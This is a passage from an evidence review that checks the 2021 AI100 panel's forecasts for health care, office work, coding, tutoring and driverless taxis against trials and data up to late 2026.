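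Language models can also read records, which is closer to the panel's idea. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026), a model checked whether emergency doctors had followed the official rules for treating sepsis. Experts agreed with it 92% of the time. Doctors randomly assigned to receive its feedback followed the rules in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the others. The biggest gap was on an item that depends partly on how doctors record the fluids they give, so some of the gain may be better paperwork. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

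The forecast about summarising was also partly right. Clinicians now use AI scribes, which make their work feel lighter but save little time, and nobody has measured the scribes' errors well.

### Babylon Health

The panel thought AI could help patients and clinicians decide when a visit was necessary, and cited Babylon Health as an example in a footnote. Babylon was a British company with an app that asked about symptoms and advised people what to do next. Its GP at Hand service also gave National Health Service patients video appointments with doctors. Investors valued the company at $4.2 billion at its peak in 2021.

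Babylon collapsed two years later. A merger fell through in August 2023, and the US business went into liquidation. Davies (2023) reported in *Online healthcare company Babylon places two units into administration* that administrators in Britain took over the holding company and the research and AI division. The AI division held the symptom checker and triage tools, according to Sifted's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023). Only the clinical business, which employed the doctors, survived, and another American company, eMed, bought it. The sale included GP at Hand and its 100,000 patients, although first reports disagreed on this, and the service now trades as eMed GP at Hand, according to NHS For Sale.

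Babylon's bankruptcy is weak evidence about whether its software gave good advice. Bean and colleagues report a later, more informative experiment in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people were also no better than a comparison group at choosing where to seek help, such as a family doctor or an emergency department. They often left out important details or did not take up the model's suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the forecast that AI would help patients decide when to see a doctor is not borne out, either for Babylon or more widely.

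### Is a doctor with AI better than either alone?

Bean's result shows why the panel's warning about human-AI teams mattered. A team can succeed by beating the person working alone, or by beating the better of the person and the AI. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 80%, the team does better than the doctor alone, but patients would have done better with the AI alone.

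In the antidepressant study that SQ9 cited, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression, some with a recommendation from a machine-learning model. The recommendations did not bring the clinicians' choices significantly closer to those of expert psychiatrists. Some wrong recommendations made the choices worse, particularly when they came with a simple explanation, which suggests that explaining an AI's reasoning can encourage people to trust it too much.

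Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected 106 such experiments, from medicine and other fields, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, the teams did better than people working alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better, presumably because people could not tell when to overrule it. Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions, which fits with scribes being better received than sepsis alerts.

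In the best-known medical test, from the same year, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors had little practice with GPT-4 and used it like a search engine instead of giving it the whole case.

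In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh's team asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' treatment, a task with fewer clear right answers. This time GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, and doctors using it did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

Both trials used written cases and a model that is now several generations old. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, better models make the second test harder to pass, because doctors outperform them in fewer cases. The Swedish mammography trial showed that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, but no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists with AI also do better than AI alone.

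The right test depends on the decision. A hospital considering a tool needs to know whether it improves on current care, and for mammograms it does. Whether a doctor should have the final word depends on whether a doctor and an AI together outperform either alone. The evidence gives little support to the panel's hope that a well-designed team would. The forecast that AI would augment doctors has been partly borne out, mostly in the weaker sense that it improves on current care.

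### Did the law hold AI back?

The panel said that worries about malpractice and compliance had limited AI in health care, but sepsis alerts seem to have been adopted too readily. Epic's first model spread to hundreds of hospitals before an outside test showed how poorly it performed, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. Singh responded to the 2021 results by calling for more oversight.

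Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, applied for US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance in March 2025 and received it on 30 April 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Thirteen Cleveland Clinic hospitals were already using the software by September 2025, before it was cleared. As CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains, clearance means that the FDA considers the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so clearance alone does not show that TREWS saves lives.

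The effect of malpractice law is harder to see, because there is no record of the tools that hospitals decided not to buy. It may have influenced the kind of AI that hospitals adopted more than the amount. With sepsis alerts, mammograms and scribes, a clinician still makes the decision or signs the note, so responsibility stays with the clinician, as courts are used to. This arrangement is sensible while doctors catch the AI's mistakes, but it could harm patients in any task where the AI is usually right when doctors overrule it.

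## Work, teaching and driving: assistants and autonomous systems

SQ9 predicted that AI would help people with everyday tasks, such as mending a sink, and take over mundane and dangerous jobs. Hundreds of millions of people now get that help, mostly from a type of product that SQ9 barely mentions. Driverless taxis are the clearest test of whether AI can take over a dangerous job.

### One model for many jobs

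SQ9 treats summarising, translation, chat and message sorting as separate applications, and in 2021 they mostly were. Developers trained a translation network on pairs of sentences in two languages, a summariser on articles with their summaries, and a program for sorting complaints on thousands of complaints that people had already labelled by urgency.

A large language model learns all of these jobs from the same training, in which it learns to predict text. That text includes translated documents, articles with summaries, and questions with answers, so predicting it well requires some ability to translate, summarise and answer. The user then describes the job in words, and nobody has to build a new program for it.

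GPT-3 could already do this in 2021, but unreliably, because it was trained to continue text, not to follow requests. It might respond to a question with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe the remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained the model to imitate good answers that people had written to sample requests. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the model to give answers that the second network scored highly. Human judges preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used much the same method.

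The panel argued that many of AI's failures come from the data and goals used in training, not from the algorithm. It didn't apply this argument to GPT-3, which turned out to be a good example. Training with a new goal and a modest amount of new data made a small network more useful than one more than a hundred times its size.

By 2025, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of the business, according to Stanford HAI. These figures don't show how heavily each one uses AI, since a company counts whether one department drafts emails with a chatbot or every department depends on it. Stanford HAI also estimates that generative AI tools, most of them free or nearly free, were worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for them. The figure a year earlier was $112 billion.

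### How much time it saves

The gains vary widely by job. According to the United Nations University's summary of the studies in the 2026 AI Index, they are roughly 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 73% in marketing output, and smaller in work that needs deeper reasoning.

The customer support figure comes from one of the best studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). A company gave 5,172 support agents an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The agents got it at different times, so the study compared those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became only a little faster and their quality slipped slightly. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it probably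 spread good agents' habits to everyone else.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a six-month randomized trial among several thousand office workers at large firms, some of whom got Microsoft's Copilot inside their usual email, document and meeting software. Those with access spent over an hour less on email each week. Their time in meetings did not change significantly, but shortening a meeting, unlike answering email faster, requires everyone in it to agree.

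Humlum and Vestergaard found even less in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accountants, teachers and journalists, and linked the answers to official records. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time. Their pay and recorded hours did not measurably change, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. The surveys were from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker, so they are better evidence of how slowly workplaces change than of what AI can do now.

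The forecast of AI as an everyday assistant is partly borne out. It would count as borne out if it covered only customer support, but the measured benefit for office work in general is small. Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots make people better at household repairs such as fixing a sink.

### Writing software

Programming became one of the main uses of generative AI. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a model reads a bug report from a real program and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to Stanford HAI.

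Results in real jobs have been less consistent. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers given a tool that suggests the next few lines of code completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

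METR, an organisation that tests AI models, got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them. When METR tried to repeat the trial with later tools, some developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

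By 2026 the tools had gone from suggesting lines of code to working through whole jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun the previous December. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports a similar case at GitHub, which rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work said the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

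Neither case has a comparison group, and both suit AI unusually well. A rewrite starts with a working program, which already shows most of what the new one should do. Deciding what to build is harder to hand over to AI. Still, companies used to avoid these jobs because of the cost, and the 26% gain from suggested lines of code is now a poor guide to what the tools can do.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that about two in ten organisations were using coding agents at scale, and that 32% had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves. UNU reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, though AI is only one possible cause.

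AI coding was not foreseen. It is a stranger omission than mathematics, because the panel knew that language models could write code.

### Tutors with and without teachers

SQ9 mentions both software that gives students hints alongside a teacher and software that teaches without one. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors, with very different results:

| Where | How students got the tutor | Result |
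|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Alongside Khan Academy exercises | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | As part of a course | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how spread out students' scores are. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. Both are large effects for education.

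Google DeepMind reported the first result, a gain of more than a year of typical progress, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). The tutor was Google's own Gemini. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap within classes. Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* (2026) that students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor they were offered. Their trial is therefore much better evidence of what happens when a school merely makes a tutor available than of how well the tutor teaches.

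The university result, from Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), is the most worrying. An earlier experiment, reported in Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), suggests one way a tutor could do harm. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They did much better in practice, but on an exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. The hints version largely avoided this harm.

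SQ9's idea of giving hints therefore looks sensible, and it matters that the tool gives hints rather than solutions. But a general chatbot will usually solve the problem if a student asks, and about four in five university students now use generative AI, according to Stanford HAI. The forecast for AI in teaching has partly come true. None of the three 2026 trials tested a course without a human teacher, and the one with the clear gain put teachers in charge.

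### Driverless taxis

Driving is both mundane and dangerous, but the panel thought driver assistance was advancing faster than driverless cars, perhaps because drivers like sharing control.

Driver assistance on sale to the public may steer and brake the car, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. A driverless taxi does all the driving within a set area and under certain conditions. This difference matters for safety. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that supervising a car is monotonous, so people's attention drifts, and many trust the system too much. Simpler assistance has a better record. Research from the same institute, which American insurers fund, found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves crashes into the vehicle in front. The evidence supports the panel's view of driver assistance for features that step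 in when the driver makes a mistake, but less clearly for those that drive while a person watches.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and most of its growth came after 2024:

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
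| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

The first and fourth figures are from *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh), the third is from Waymo (2026), and the others are from FutureSearch, a forecasting service. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo had reached 14 cities by September.

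There has probably been some growth since March, although the official figure is flat. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year before. But between July and September its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. The cars also stopped for help from Waymo's remote staff about four times per 100 rides. An empty taxi still uses electricity, takes up road space and sometimes needs a person's attention, so removing the driver saves less than it first appears to.

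The best independent safety study is from IIHS. Crash rates are hard to compare because companies must report even minor scrapes, while people don't report about half of all crashes. The researchers read the companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless Waymo travel. The rate was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same places, which implies that people would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

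The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The full paper, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to rear-end another vehicle. They were also 40% less likely to be hit from behind, so their caution does not seem to cause crashes by surprising the driver behind.

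Waymo's own analysis is more recent and covers much more driving, over 270 million miles to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo stands to gain from a good result, but its injury figure is almost the same as the institute's. Deaths are harder to judge because American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to country lanes or snow.

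Regulators still have doubts about driverless cars on faster roads. On 11 November 2026, California restricted Waymo's use of freeways, and within a week the company suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to FutureSearch. Waymo then filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles.

Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to data from the firm Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Waymo may not be the whole cause, since other things could have changed over the same period.

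Driverless taxis partly bear out the forecast that AI could take over dangerous tasks. Their safety benefit is well measured where they run, but their use is still limited. In the years IIHS studied, human drivers in the same areas covered about 4,400 miles for every driverless mile.

### Is AI paying its way?

When the third AI100 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out in November 2026, Constantin reports, panel chair Michael Wooldridge said that general-purpose AI tools had gone since 2021 from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality". In its main findings, which Smith reproduces, the panel said that AI was already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, all fields that people had believed were beyond its reach. SQ9 mentioned these fields only in passing, if at all.

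In 2021 the panel thought general-purpose learning methods were running into limits of data and computing. That warning came just before ChatGPT, and those methods produced most of the progress over the next five years. The 2026 panel says that making models bigger is running into the same limits, and it may be right this time.

The 2026 panel also says that "AI is not yet paying its way," because the effects do not show up in national economic statistics or in companies' returns. This seems hard to reconcile with the sales figures. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credits demand for AI for an 82% rise in Google's cloud revenue in a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

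But revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain. Some of it also circulates within the industry, as when Anthropic rents computers from Google. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, mainly because of expensive computing contracts. The panel's sentence is therefore a fair description of profits so far, but a weaker judgment of whether AI is useful. The $172 billion that American consumers gain each year is only about half a percent of US economic output, and most of it would not appear in the output statistics because people pay little or nothing for the tools.

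The gap between what individuals gain from AI and what companies earn from it looks like the integration problem that the 2021 panel described. Tinkoff and colleagues found that companies were still trying to capture more of the benefit that workers get from using AI on their own. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were using AI agents at scale, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Small firms often can't pay people to reorganise work around the software as large companies can, even when they have the same models.

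Still, the limits of the models, not integration, held back a general assistant in 2021. GPT-3 could not have rewritten Bun in any workplace. Now that models have improved, the panel's diagnosis fits many workplaces better than it did then. Programming is the main exception, probably because software teams already had automatic tests and a routine for reviewing each other's changes, so an AI agent could join in without the team reorganising much.
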